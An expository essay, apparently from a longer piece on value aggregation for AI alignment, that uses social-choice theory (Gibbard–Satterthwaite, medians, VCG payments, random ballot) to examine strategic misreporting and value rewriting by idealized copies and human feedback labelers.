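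The difficulty returns when someone has to choose from the set. Suppose one copy nominates the clinic, another nominates the park, and a third values the clinic at 10, the library at 9 and the park at 0. If the third copy honestly nominates the clinic, the set contains only the clinic and the park, and a fair lottery between them gives that copy an average value of 5. If it nominates the library instead, the set contains all three projects and the average rises to 6.33. The copy gains because it cares about every project the lottery might pick, not only the best one, as an optimist would, or the worst one, as a pessimist would.

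In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied voting procedures that involve chance. Some of them, such as random ballot, are strategy-proof.

### What the theorem leaves open

A rule fails to be strategy-proof if one participant can gain by misreporting at one profile. The theorem does not show how common such profiles are. Endriss writes that every voting rule can be manipulated, "but not in all profiles". If all three copies in the Borda example had ranked A first, none could have gained by misreporting.

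The theorem also doesn't show that a single misreport would matter in a given large election. In Endriss's simplified version of the 2000 presidential election in Florida, Bush has 49% of the vote, Gore 40% and Nader 11%. Nader's supporters prefer Gore to Bush, so as a group they have a reason to vote for Gore. But nearly all of them would have to switch for Gore to win, and one voter switching alone would not change the result. The theorem guarantees that a single voter can gain by misreporting in some profile, but that profile may be one in which Gore trails by a single vote.

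A ranking also doesn't show how much a misreporter gains. The copy that made B win in the Borda example might think B much better than A or only slightly better. Other participants may also benefit from a misreport, as the clinic's two supporters did when Ruth's copy wrote "clinic". Conitzer and Walsh (2016), in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, therefore use "manipulation" as a technical term for strategic misreporting, though they also give reasons why it can be undesirable.

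Fear of a bad result might deter some misreports. In the Borda example, the two copies that responded to the third risked electing C because both changed their reports. Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, prove that this risk is not always present. Under any rule with at least three attainable options and no dictator, there is some profile where a voter can gain by misreporting and cannot end up worse off, whichever of the voters with similar preferences do the same.

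The Borda example contains a safe answer of this kind. If one or both of the two copies reply with A, D, C, B instead of A, C, D, B, A still wins. When both do, A has six points, D five, C four and B three. The third copy then has no report that would make B win, so A wins as it would under honest voting.

Vlek lists three reasons why people might not take such an opportunity: ignorance, integrity and stupidity. She quotes a guide to political philosophy that calls the ignorance and stupidity "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". This is reassuring for real voters, but an idealized copy is by design neither ignorant nor stupid, so integrity may be the only one of the three that still keeps it from misreporting.

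### Which assumptions idealization could change

Idealization bears most directly on the theorem's assumption that every ranking is possible. If reflection brought everyone to the same first choice, any rule that respects unanimity would select it, so no reasoner would want a different result or misreport to get one.

Partial agreement helps less than one might expect. The three copies in the Borda example agreed that C was third and D last, and disagreed only about the order of A and B. A majority vote between A and B would have been strategy-proof, but to hold one, the designer would have had to know before collecting any reports that only A and B were in contention. If the rule uses the reports to pick the finalists, a copy can misreport to change which options are chosen.

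If the designer knows in advance that every idealized copy will rank being turned into paperclips last, the designer can safely leave that option off the ballot. But if three pizza toppings remain and reflection could lead a copy to any ranking of them, the theorem still applies to the toppings, so agreement about the terrible option does not make a rule for choosing among the acceptable ones strategy-proof.

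Reflection could also give verdicts a common structure without making them agree. If all copies had single-peaked preferences over one line of options, the median rule would be strategy-proof. Decisions about several quantities at once are harder. Suppose copies must set budgets for a sea wall and for pumps, and the amount each copy would spend on pumps depends on the height of the wall. Border and Jordan, in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, found that the dictatorship result still holds when issues depend on each other in this way, even if preferences follow a simple quadratic formula.

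Idealization is unlikely to offer a way around the theorem by eliminating the preference profiles its proofs rely on. According to *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain* (2015), the known proofs from Gibbard's onward all make critical use of profiles in which everyone prefers one option to another, as everyone prefers C to B in the last row of the table. People who know more and reason better should still agree on at least some comparisons.

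The designer chooses the remaining conditions. Idealizing the participants does not change whether the rule names one winner, whether it uses chance, or how many options can win. The theorem also makes no assumption about what participants know. It proves that a profitable misreport exists at some profile, and better-informed copies are more likely to recognize that profile when it arises.

The theorem assumes that participants judge a report only by the option it helps to select. A copy might prefer B to A and still refuse to make B win by misstating its verdict. If every copy were like that, they would submit honest rankings even under a Borda count.

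## The case for rules that make honesty the best policy

A designer who does not want to rely on the copies to be honest can look for a rule that never rewards a misreport. Economists call this kind of work *mechanism design*. They assume participants will do whatever serves them best and look for rules under which this still leads to a good result.

Strategy-proof rules are especially useful for idealized copies because they don't depend on secrecy. A copy can know the rule, the tie-break and every other report and still gain nothing by misreporting, so making the copies better informed does no harm. The designer can also take the reports at face value, which was impossible when the copies setting the flood budget submitted 0, 0 and 10.

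The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no rule can make honesty always the best policy when there are three or more options and participants may rank them in any order, unless the rule uses chance or has a dictator. The designer must therefore limit the choice to two options, rely on preferences that follow a restricted pattern, charge participants for influence, or draw lots.

### Asking for verdicts directly

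The *revelation principle* generalizes the argument about agents who play each participant's dominant strategy. If every copy has a dominant strategy in a procedure, the designer can achieve the same result by asking the copies for their verdicts and playing those strategies on their behalf. Nisan proves the principle this way in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. It applies even to procedures with debates, bargaining and several rounds of voting, so under this condition they can't achieve anything that a simple ballot can't.

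The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, credits Gibbard's 1973 paper with the first version of the revelation principle. Roger Myerson and other economists extended it to procedures in which a participant's best strategy depends on what it expects the others to do. In these procedures, honesty is best only on average, and only if the others are honest too and the designer has judged the participants' expectations correctly.

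The principle saves the designer a search but does not improve the decision. The rule that LeGrand and colleagues proposed, which exaggerates on each participant's behalf, would give the designer honest reports but still set the flood budget at 3.33 million, the same figure the exaggerating copies produced.

Economists also use the revelation principle to prove that some goals are out of reach. In the Academy's example, Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Ideally they would trade whenever Peter values it more. But if each names a price and they trade at the midpoint, Erika does better by naming more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter by naming less than it is worth to him. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, then even in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least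 0.25. Without outside money, no rule that rewards honesty and leaves both of them free to walk away can bring about every worthwhile trade. By the revelation principle, no other form of haggling can either.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply an older result about strategy-proof rules to the training of AI systems. Under any such rule, each participant in effect faces a menu of outcomes that depends only on the other reports, and receives its favourite item on that menu. Averaging fails this test. When the other two copies report honestly, the one that wants a flood budget of 6 million can bring about any average from 1.67 million to 5 million, but its honest report produces only 3.67 million.

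### A majority vote between two options

With two options, a participant's menu contains both if its vote is pivotal and only one otherwise. Either way, an honest vote gets the participant the best option on its menu.

The drawback is that someone must choose the two options. In the town with the bequest, the library would beat either the clinic or the park by three votes to two, and the clinic would beat the park by the same margin. An official who wanted the clinic could get it by leaving the library off the ballot, even though all five copies would then vote honestly.

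Whoever picks the pair can sometimes make any option win. This is true for the three copies in the two-stage vote, whose rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so each option wins if it is paired with the option it beats. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out this pattern in 1785.

If the copies chose the two options themselves, the incentive to misreport would return, as it would have in the Borda example. Two-option voting therefore suits decisions where the two options are already given, such as whether to accept an existing proposal. It helps little with an open question about what an AI should do.

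### The median

A designer who knows something about the shape of the copies' preferences can allow many more options. If preferences over the flood budget are single-peaked, the town can spend the *median*, the middle reported amount. If the ideals are 2, 3 and 6 million, it spends 3 million.

The copy that wants 3 gets it. The copy that wants 6 can report 10, but 3 will still be in the middle, and reporting less than 3 would lower the budget. Likewise, the copy that wants 2 cannot lower the budget by reporting 0, and reporting more than 3 would raise it. None of them would do better even if it knew what the others had submitted.

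The median is also arguably the democratic choice. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, majority votes between pairs of options select the median ideal (recounted in Weymark, 2011, *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*). Here two of the three copies prefer 3 million to any larger amount, and two prefer it to any smaller one.

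Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified a whole family of such rules. He considered rules that ask each participant only for its ideal, treat all participants alike, and never choose an outcome when everyone prefers some other one. Every strategy-proof rule of this kind takes the median of the participants' reports together with some fixed ballots, which the designer fills in beforehand. The number of fixed ballots is one less than the number of participants. With three copies there are two, and the designer's choice of them makes a large difference:

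| Fixed ballots | Budget when the ideals are 2, 3 and 6 |
|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 3 |
| 0 and 0 | 2 |
| 10 and 10 | 6 |
| 3.33 and 6.67 | 3.33 |

The first row is the ordinary median. With both fixed ballots at 0, the budget can never exceed the lowest ideal, so a single copy can hold spending down but all three must agree to raise it. A designer who shared Yudkowsky's view that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about could set the fixed ballots this way. The last row gives the same result as averaging with exaggerated reports. Renault and Trannoy's formula for the outcome of average voting is therefore a member of Moulin's family, and a designer who likes that outcome can reach it without false reports.

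The requirement that a rule never choose an outcome everyone wants to change excludes some useless rules. Weymark notes that without it, the designer can use one more fixed ballot than there are participants. With three copies, the designer could set four fixed ballots at 5 million, and the town would spend 5 million even if every copy wanted 2 million. Such a rule is strategy-proof because nobody's report has any effect.

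Even the ordinary median has bad equilibria. If all three copies report 9, the town spends 9 million, and no copy can change this alone. The Academy mentions that mechanisms in general may have a good equilibrium and several inferior ones. But under the median rule, a copy can reach the bad equilibrium only by giving up an honest report that would serve it at least as well in every case and better in some.

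A more serious drawback is that the median does not reflect how much anyone cares. The town would still spend 3 million even if the copy that wants 6 million foresaw a catastrophe from spending so little and the other two would hardly mind spending 6 million.

The designer must also be right about the shape of the preferences. A copy might conclude that the town should either spend 10 million on a wall that will stop any flood or spend nothing, because half a wall would waste money. It ranks 10 first, 0 second and 5 last. If the other two copies report 0 and 5, its honest report of 10 produces a budget of 5, its last choice. By reporting 0, it gets its second choice.

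Decisions with several dimensions are harder to handle, and Moulin called an extension to two dimensions "a difficult but motivating goal". Taking a separate median for each dimension works if preferences are *separable*, meaning that what a participant wants on one dimension does not depend on what happens on another. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes the strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences on one dimension and extends the account to separable preferences on several.

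Without separability, a copy can do better by misreporting. Suppose a copy wants to spend 10 million on a sea wall and nothing on pumps, but would want to spend 10 million on pumps if there were no wall. The other two copies report 0 for the wall, so its median will be 0 whatever the first copy reports. For pumps, the other two report 0 and 10 million. The town therefore gets no flood defences if the first copy honestly reports its ideal of 0 for pumps, but gets the pumps if that copy reports 10 million.

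Taking a separate median for each project can also produce a decision that nobody wants. Suppose three copies each want to spend 10 million on a different project and nothing on the other two. For every project the reports are 10, 0 and 0, so the median is 0 and the town spends nothing. If each copy judges a budget by its straight-line distance from its ideal, all three would prefer to split 10 million equally among the projects.

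### Paying for influence

A rule that only selects a winner can deter misreporting only through its choice of winner. If participants also care about money, the designer can charge them for changing the result. The best-known way to do this is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, which three economists developed in separate papers. Each participant reports how much money every option is worth to it, and the option with the highest total wins. Each participant then pays the amount by which its participation leaves the others worse off.

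Suppose three copies choose between A and B. The table shows how much more each values A than B, with a minus sign where it prefers B:

| Copy | Value of A over B | Combined value for the other two | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +30 | −20 | 20 |
| Second | +20 | −10 | 10 |
| Third | −40 | +50 | 0 |

The values add up to +10, so A wins. Without the first copy, B would have won, and the other two would together have been 20 better off, so the first copy pays 20. The second copy pays 10 for the same reason. The third copy doesn't change the outcome, so it pays nothing. It could make B win by claiming to value B at more than 50 above A, but it would then pay 50 for an outcome worth 40 to it.

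The first copy cannot reduce its bill by understating how much it wants A. As long as A wins, the bill stays at 20, because it depends only on what the others report. If the first copy understates so much that B wins, it saves 20 but loses something worth 30.

Nisan writes the payment of participant *i*, when option *a* wins, as the highest total that the others could have had from any option, minus the total they get from *a*:

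*pᵢ* = max over *b* of Σⱼ≠ᵢ *vⱼ*(*b*) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *vⱼ*(*a*)

Here *vⱼ*(*a*) is the value that participant *j* reports for option *a*. Participant *i* cannot affect the first term. Apart from that fixed amount, its payoff after payment is its own value for the winner plus everyone else's reported value for it. It therefore wants the option with the highest combined total to win, and an honest report makes the rule choose that option.

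Unlike the median, this mechanism takes account of how much people care, and it works for any number of options. But it depends on money. Nisan calls the existence of money an assumption, though a fairly reasonable one in many circumstances. It is much less reasonable for a hypothetical copy, which owns nothing and exists only within a calculation. The designer could charge the real person instead, but then a rich person's copy could outbid a poor person's on a matter that the poor person cared about far more. And if the decision concerned the whole future of an economy run by AI, the copies might not expect money to be worth anything afterwards.

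A designer could instead give each copy an equal stock of influence over later decisions and use that as the currency. But the proof requires an extra unit of currency to be worth the same to a copy whatever happens, and a unit of influence is worth more to a copy with important votes still to come than to one that has already won everything it cares about. And if the copies could rank the possible packages of present and later decisions in any order, Gibbard's theorem would apply to the packages.

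The mechanism is also vulnerable to collusion, because it protects only against copies that misreport alone. Suppose the first two copies agree to claim +60 each. If either claim were removed, the remaining values would still favour A by 20, so neither copy changes the result, neither pays, and neither has a reason to break the agreement. By claiming 1,000 each, they could get A without paying even if it would leave the third copy worse off by 400. Copies that had "grown up farther together", as CEV requires, might find such agreements easy to reach.

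The payments also cause a problem. In the original example the first two copies pay 30 in total, and the town might think it fair to return 10 to each of the three. The third copy would then have a reason to exaggerate. If it claims to prefer B by 49 instead of 40, A still wins, but the other two now pay 29 and 19, so the total rises to 48 and the third copy's share to 16. To keep everyone honest, the money may have to go to somebody outside the group, which is impossible when the group is all of humanity.

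At other times the payments are too small. If a bridge costs 100 and three citizens value it at 50, 40 and 30, the mechanism approves it and charges them 30, 20 and 10, which leaves 40 of the cost unpaid. The mechanism can also ensure that Erika sells her piano to Peter whenever he values it more than she does, but only with a subsidy. If the piano is worth 0.2 to her and 0.8 to him, he pays 0.2 and she receives 0.8, so the subsidy is 0.6.

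Researchers have nevertheless proposed such payments for AI training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such schemes for combining the wishes of several parties who fine-tune a model together. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) avoid payments in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* because they consider them often impractical, even for people using real money.

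### Random ballot

A designer who has no currency and cannot restrict preferences can still use chance. *Random ballot* draws one report at random and carries out its first choice. A report has an effect only if the rule draws it, and then the participant gets whatever it named. Each participant should therefore name its favourite, whatever it knows or believes about the others.

Gibbard proved in 1977 that if there are at least three options and participants may rank them in any order, random ballot is the only rule that treats all participants alike, never chooses an option when everyone prefers some other one, and never lets a participant improve its prospects by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention a later theorem with a similar conclusion for a broad class of single-peaked preferences over several dimensions, so a designer who cannot use medians there may end up with random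 ballot.

In the town, random ballot gives the clinic and the park a 40% chance each and the library 20%. The library has the smallest chance although it would beat either rival in a majority vote. The park has a 40% chance although three of the five copies rank it last.

A better lottery for the town would draw two of the three projects at random and hold a majority vote between them. This is also strategy-proof, and it gives the library a two-thirds chance, the clinic one third and the park none. It is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because it sometimes chooses an option when everyone prefers the same alternative. For example, if all five copies ranked the library first, the draw would still leave it out a third of the time. With two acceptable options and two terrible ones, the vote would be between the terrible ones one time in six.

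Gibbard thought random ballot "leaves too much to chance". This objection is weaker when a group makes many small decisions. If a town used random ballot for a thousand minor grants, a minority with 1% of the ballots would probably decide about ten of them. But if the town made all its decisions in a single draw, that minority would have a 1% chance of deciding everything. An AI acting on humanity's combined wishes might face something close to a single draw.

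Random ballot also misses compromises. Suppose one copy values A at 10 and B at 0, another values B at 10 and A at 0, and both value C at 9. The lottery gives each an average of 5 and never chooses C. Both would prefer C to the lottery, so a designer might hold the lottery only if the copies fail to agree on something better.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested this kind of bargaining for a person who is unsure which ethical theory is correct. In his *parliamentary model*, delegates representing the theories negotiate in an imaginary parliament. In the original version, each delegate has a chance of becoming dictator if the negotiations fail. In a 2023 note on Arbital's CEV page, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this fallback gives dangerous power to anyone who wants to harm others.

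In the note's example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth +1, nothing 0 and hell −100, then failed negotiations leave everyone else with at best a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell. The average is −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore "steal the entire future", in Yudkowsky's words, by demanding every resource in return for doing no harm.

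Yudkowsky thought this was more than enough reason not to bargain from a random-dictator starting point. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Strategy-proofness does not help here, because the 1% need not lie. According to the note, they really want the harm and are not threatening it as a tactic. Cederborg's objection concerns bargaining, but a random ballot without bargaining would still carry a 1% chance of hell. The designer could keep such options off the ballot, but would then have to decide which wishes to exclude, just as the town official had to decide which two projects to put to the vote.

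### Honest feedback for language models

The same trade-offs appear when developers train language models on human feedback. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested two recent methods for training models on feedback from people with conflicting preferences and found that neither is strategy-proof.

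One of them, MaxMin-RLHF, tries to make the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. In the paper's counterexample, two labelers judge two responses by two features, which might be detail and humour. Response *a* scores 0.5 on each. Response *b* scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on humour. The first labeler cares only about detail, and the second gives half weight to each feature. If the first labeler pretends to dislike humour as much as it likes detail, the scores change as follows:

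| | Response *a* | Response *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler's true score | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second labeler's true score | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lower of the two true scores | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| First labeler's false score | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lower score after the misreport | 0 | 0.375 |

When all labelers report honestly, the method chooses *a*. If the first labeler pretends to suffer from a feature it does not care about, the method chooses *b* instead, and that labeler's true satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

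The other method adds up everyone's satisfaction, and a single labeler can ruin its results by misreporting. Suppose one response pleases nearly everyone, while another gives one labeler a tiny benefit, gives everyone else almost nothing, and has a great deal of some feature that nobody cares about. If that labeler claims to care intensely about the feature, the method chooses the second response, and nearly all the satisfaction the group could have had is lost.

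Preventing this can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labelers, any strategy-proof method achieves, in the worst case, no more than about 1/*k* of the highest possible total satisfaction. They translate the training problem into an election and apply the theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite. Suppose 100 labelers each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them, and all have the same second choice, worth almost 1. Everything else is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice would yield nearly 100 in total, but random ballot never selects it and yields about 1.

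The bound describes the worst case and allows labelers to have any preferences over the responses. To do better, the paper proposes a method that estimates how much weight each labeler gives to each feature, then takes the median across labelers for each feature separately. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method scores each possible policy using the least favourable medians consistent with the data and picks the policy with the highest score.

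Its guarantees assume that each labeler's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, that the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others, and that each labeler judges enough varied examples. Taking separate medians for walls and pumps requires something similar to the second assumption, that preferences about one do not depend on the other. If every labeler's weights were known exactly, nobody could gain by misreporting. Because the weights are estimated, a small incentive to misreport remains. It shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons.

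The paper also proves that the chosen policy approaches the best possible one as the number of labelers and comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight, which happens when opinions lie evenly around the average but not when they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +4. The average is +1, so more of the feature would increase total satisfaction, but the median stays at −1 however many labelers take part. The method then removes the feature because a majority mildly dislikes it, even though a large minority strongly wants it.

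Wojtowicz and colleagues (2026) keep the assumption about weighted sums but have participants vote separately on each question the system will face, instead of combining the labelers' weights. A majority vote on each question is strategy-proof because every question has two possible answers and a participant's total satisfaction is the sum of its satisfaction with the separate answers. Random ballot is also strategy-proof here, and developers need not hold an actual lottery. Under the paper's assumptions, they can train one model whose varied answers give each participant the same average satisfaction as the lottery would, at least to any desired accuracy. Even participants who know all this have no reason to misreport, as long as their reports cannot change their chances in the lottery.

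The paper even finds that ordinary training on human feedback is strategy-proof in a special case, where labelers always pick the response they prefer and the mix of questions is the same in training as in use. Each labeler then benefits as much from the trained model, on average, as from a random ballot on every question. This is consistent with the incentive to misreport under a Borda count, because the model in this special case only chooses between pairs of responses, with some randomness. A developer who used the same feedback to pick the single best of several responses would restore the incentive to misreport.

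The worst case for random ballot is even worse here than in the 2025 bound. When a majority has a weak preference and a small group has a very strong opposing one, random ballot can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, but did not find it. Random ballot lost only a limited share of the possible satisfaction in all four datasets. However, those choices came from ordinary people answering narrow questions. Reflection might soften strong minority views, but it might also lead a few copies to conclude that something the majority barely notices is a catastrophe.

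## The case for reading values instead of asking for them

Strategy-proof rules remove the incentive to lie, but they have drawbacks. The median doesn't reflect how much anyone cares, and random ballot can miss an option that nearly everyone would accept. A designer who could find out what the copies value without asking them could avoid these drawbacks. An idealized copy is a calculation, and whoever runs a calculation can in principle inspect it. If the designer can see that Ruth's copy considers the library best, the designer can use that ranking even if the copy would rather write "clinic".

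Reading values would also let the designer choose a pooling rule on its merits. The town could average the three copies' ideals and spend 3.67 million on flood defences. It could use a Borda count, which would give the bequest to the library. It could also let strong wishes outweigh weak ones without everybody claiming the maximum strength.

### Voters that cannot lie

Philosophers already use voting rules in a setting where no voter can misreport. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask what people should do when unsure which moral theory is right. They treat each theory as a voter, its ranking of the available actions as a ballot, and the person's confidence in the theory as the ballot's weight.

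In one of their cases, a manager called Jason must hire one of three applicants. A is a single mother with no other prospect of work, B is the best qualified, and C is a young black man from a poor background. Jason divides his confidence among three moral views:

| Moral view | Jason's confidence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory, which favours compassion | 30% | A, B, C |
| A non-consequentialist view that considers only qualifications | 30% | B, C, A |
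| A consequentialist view that considers the benefit to society | 40% | C, A, B |

A Borda count weighted by confidence gives C 110 points, A 100 and B 90, so Jason should hire C. If virtue theory were a person, it would have a reason to lie, because submitting the ranking B, A, C would raise B to 120 points and stop C, its last choice, from winning. But Jason works out what each theory recommends and fills in the ballots himself. As MacAskill and colleagues put it, nobody needs to worry about theories "lying".

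Some voting rules always select the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, if there is one, and they have a reputation for giving voters few opportunities to vote strategically. MacAskill and colleagues give that advantage no weight when choosing a rule, because moral theories don't vote strategically. Borda's remark that his scheme was only for honest men is no objection to using it here, for the same reason. They reject the head-to-head rules because becoming more confident in a theory can then lead to a result that the theory ranks lower, which never happens under a Borda count.

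The comparison with idealized copies is imperfect, because what virtue theory recommends does not depend on how Jason will combine it with other views, whereas a copy can learn about the pooling rule and respond to it. Jason could still manipulate the result himself. If he wanted to hire A, he could persuade himself that he had 40% confidence in virtue theory and only 30% in the consequentialist view, and A would then win with 110 points.

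### Which proposals read and which ask

Under CEV, the AI would read people's values instead of asking for them. Yudkowsky suggests that it might start from a complete readout of a person's brain or from an approximate model of their mind. In Fred's case, the AI would find his hatred of Steve in the history of his mind, whatever reason Fred gave for wanting to kill Steve.

*New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* describes MetaEthical.AI, another proposal of this kind. It starts from the procedure a person's brain uses to make decisions and works out what utility function that procedure would arrive at if it made better decisions without "unrelated distortions of value".

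HCH and Christiano's 2012 proposal both rely on asking people for their values, because the output of each is whatever answer the person chooses to give. *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on Arbital, defines the value of a possible world as how good the essay's author would judge that world to be after idealized reflection. This counts as reading values if the AI has access to the judgment itself, and as asking for them if it has access only to a statement of the judgment.

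If a designer asked many people for their values and averaged the answers, each person could misreport their values to shift the average. The designer could also inspect their reasoning, but that would be a different proposal, which uses their reasoning instead of their chosen answers.

Looking inside a copy is not enough to avoid the problem. An AI that models Ruth's copy to predict what the copy will write on its slip will correctly predict "clinic". To arrive at "library", the AI must distinguish what the copy thinks is best from what it plans to write, and the same calculation contains both.

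CEV might also end with people being asked what they want, since Yudkowsky expected direct voting to replace it once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their deeper wishes. People that wise would presumably also notice when voting for their second choice would serve them better than voting for their first.

### Rewriting one's own values

In January 2010, contributors to an online discussion considered a scheme in which AIs, each programmed with one person's values, would negotiate over the future. One contributor warned that people could exaggerate their values when programming their AIs. Someone whose ideal amount of a good was 6 could give their AI an ideal of 12 and have it settle for 6 in return for concessions on something else. The contributor expected this problem unless the designer could extract sincere and accurate values directly from people's brains.

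Another contributor replied that direct extraction had the same weakness, because people could strategically rewrite their own preferences. Their later selves might be unhappy with the result, but their earlier selves would have got what they wanted.

In the flood budget example, the three copies want to spend 2, 3 and 6 million, so an accurate reading gives an average of 3.67 million. Suppose the copy that wants 6 million makes itself want 10 million before anyone reads its values. The average rises to 5 million. The budget is then 1 million too low by the copy's old standard, compared with 2.33 million before, but 5 million too low by its new standard.

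The other two copies could respond by making themselves want to spend nothing. The town would then spend 3.33 million, the same amount as when all three exaggerated their reports. This is worse in one respect, because a better reader might recover the verdicts behind false reports, but these copies would really want 0, 0 and 10 million.

Gibbard's general theorem can still apply to reading values if copies can change their values at will, because adopting values before a reading is an action that helps determine the outcome. When it does apply, some copy will sometimes get a better outcome, judged by its original values, if it adopts different ones.

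Economists call a similar tactic *strategic delegation*. Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a bargainer can gain by sending an agent whose incentives differ from the bargainer's own. John Vickers showed in 1985 that a firm's owners can earn more profit by hiring a manager who does not simply maximize profit.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both maximize profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. One owner then hires a manager who likes selling for its own sake and values each sale at 3 more than it earns. The rival knows this manager will produce a lot, so it cuts its own output to 3. The manager produces 6, the price is 3, and the owner earns 18. If both owners hire such managers, each firm makes 5 units and earns only 10.

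An owner gains from such a manager only if the rival knows about the manager. If the rival didn't know and went on making 4 units, the price would fall to 2 and the owner would earn 12. Under an averaging rule, a copy can gain by rewriting its values even if the other copies don't know, because the rule responds directly to those values.

The best values to adopt also depend on the voting rule. In 2010 the economist Bård Harstad analysed districts that send representatives to negotiate over a shared project. A reluctant representative can demand better terms, but an enthusiastic one is more likely to be included in the winning majority. The larger the majority required, the more a district gains from sending someone reluctant.

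Changing one's values is harder than lying about them, at least for people. Nobody can simply decide to want 10 million spent on flood defences, although a person can influence what they want by choosing which books to read and whom to talk to. Idealized copies may have more control over what they want, since CEV is based on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were.

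A copy that rewrites its values also loses the ability to adjust its answer. Suppose that, before the reading, the copy that wanted 2 million comes to want 8. The ideals are now 3, 8 and 10, and their average is 7, more than the 6 that the third copy originally wanted. A copy that had only planned to lie could report 7 instead of 10 and bring the average down to 6, but the rewritten copy would no longer want to. This matters for CEV because people's extrapolated wishes may be used to redesign the whole system, so values adopted to win one decision could shape all the later ones. But if the town consults the copies once and then ends the calculation, the copy never has to live with its new values, and the real person gets a larger budget and has the same wishes as before.

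### Changing who counts and what they want

Baum's paper on biasing a society's combined values describes tampering that can begin long before anyone is idealized, and much of it works even if the AI reads everyone's values perfectly.

One way to shift the result is to change whose values count. If the copy that wants to spend 6 million could add a fourth participant who sincerely wanted 10 million, the average would rise from 3.67 million to 5.25 million, which is more than the copy could achieve by lying. Baum points out that if AI systems were allowed to participate, someone could mass-produce supporters by copying software onto new hardware. He also imagines a country that builds a powerful AI to follow the values of everyone alive. A second country, which has spent its money on weapons, kills everyone in the first, and the AI then follows the second country's values.

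Another method is to change what the participants value, by persuasion, propaganda or forced assimilation. Baum thinks an AI that measures people's present values may be as vulnerable to this as elections are. He suggests that CEV may avoid the problem, though it may face other kinds of manipulation.

How well CEV would avoid the influence of propaganda depends on what the propaganda changed. If a campaign convinced people that a sea wall would poison the harbour, copies that know more would drop the belief and any wishes based on it. But if the campaign made people care less about those who live near the sea, the copies might keep that attitude even if they knew more about harbours and reasoned flawlessly.

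A designer cannot discard every value that someone deliberately instilled, because teachers and moral philosophers also try to change what people value, and Baum considers this good. The designer needs a standard for separating acceptable from unacceptable influence. Baum argues that this standard cannot come from society's combined values, just as the rule for combining those values cannot.

The designers could also tamper with the result. Baum describes designers who survey all the ethically defensible ways to measure and combine values, work out which one favours them, and choose it. Yudkowsky's paper gives an example of how even well-meaning people might do this. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes and agree to include all of humanity. They would still want the AI to extrapolate people's wishes far enough that, as they expect, everyone would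 embrace Islam. Outsiders would find such a choice harder to check than a count of paper ballots, because few people could verify an AI's account of what billions of minds would want after reflection.

### Reading early and discounting leverage

One defence against rewriting is to read a copy's values before it learns that anyone will pool them, when it has no strategic reason to change them. The designer must know when the copy finds out and get a usable verdict from it before then. But if the copy is supposed to know everything the AI knows, it will know about the pooling too, so the designer can read early only by settling for a less informed copy.

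The real person may also have known about the scheme before anyone made the copy. If a government announced that it would read everyone's values in ten years, people would have ten years to change their own values and each other's. The government could use people's values from before the announcement, but it would need a record of them, and it would have to ignore everything people had honestly learned since. No cut-off date would undo older injustices. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to nature and future generations, and that these values would have much more influence today if colonizers had not killed so many Indigenous people.

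Another defence is to discount any values that a copy adopted for leverage. Yudkowsky's proposal includes two checks that might help. In one, the AI checks whether Fred wants a given desire to count before working out what his extrapolated self wants. This would catch a desire that Fred is ashamed of, but not one adopted for leverage, because a copy that made itself want 10 million did so in order for that desire to count.

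The other check is to look at where a desire came from, as the AI does with Fred's wish to kill Steve. The AI would find that the copy wanted 6 million until it learned about the averaging rule, so the AI would enter 6 million instead of 10 million. If copies expected the AI to do this reliably, they would have no reason to rewrite their values.

Reading values works better for copies than for living people. Whoever runs a copy can save every stage of the calculation and compare the copy's values before and after it learned the pooling rule. A living person's brain keeps no such record, and people who change themselves for strategic reasons may later forget why they did it.

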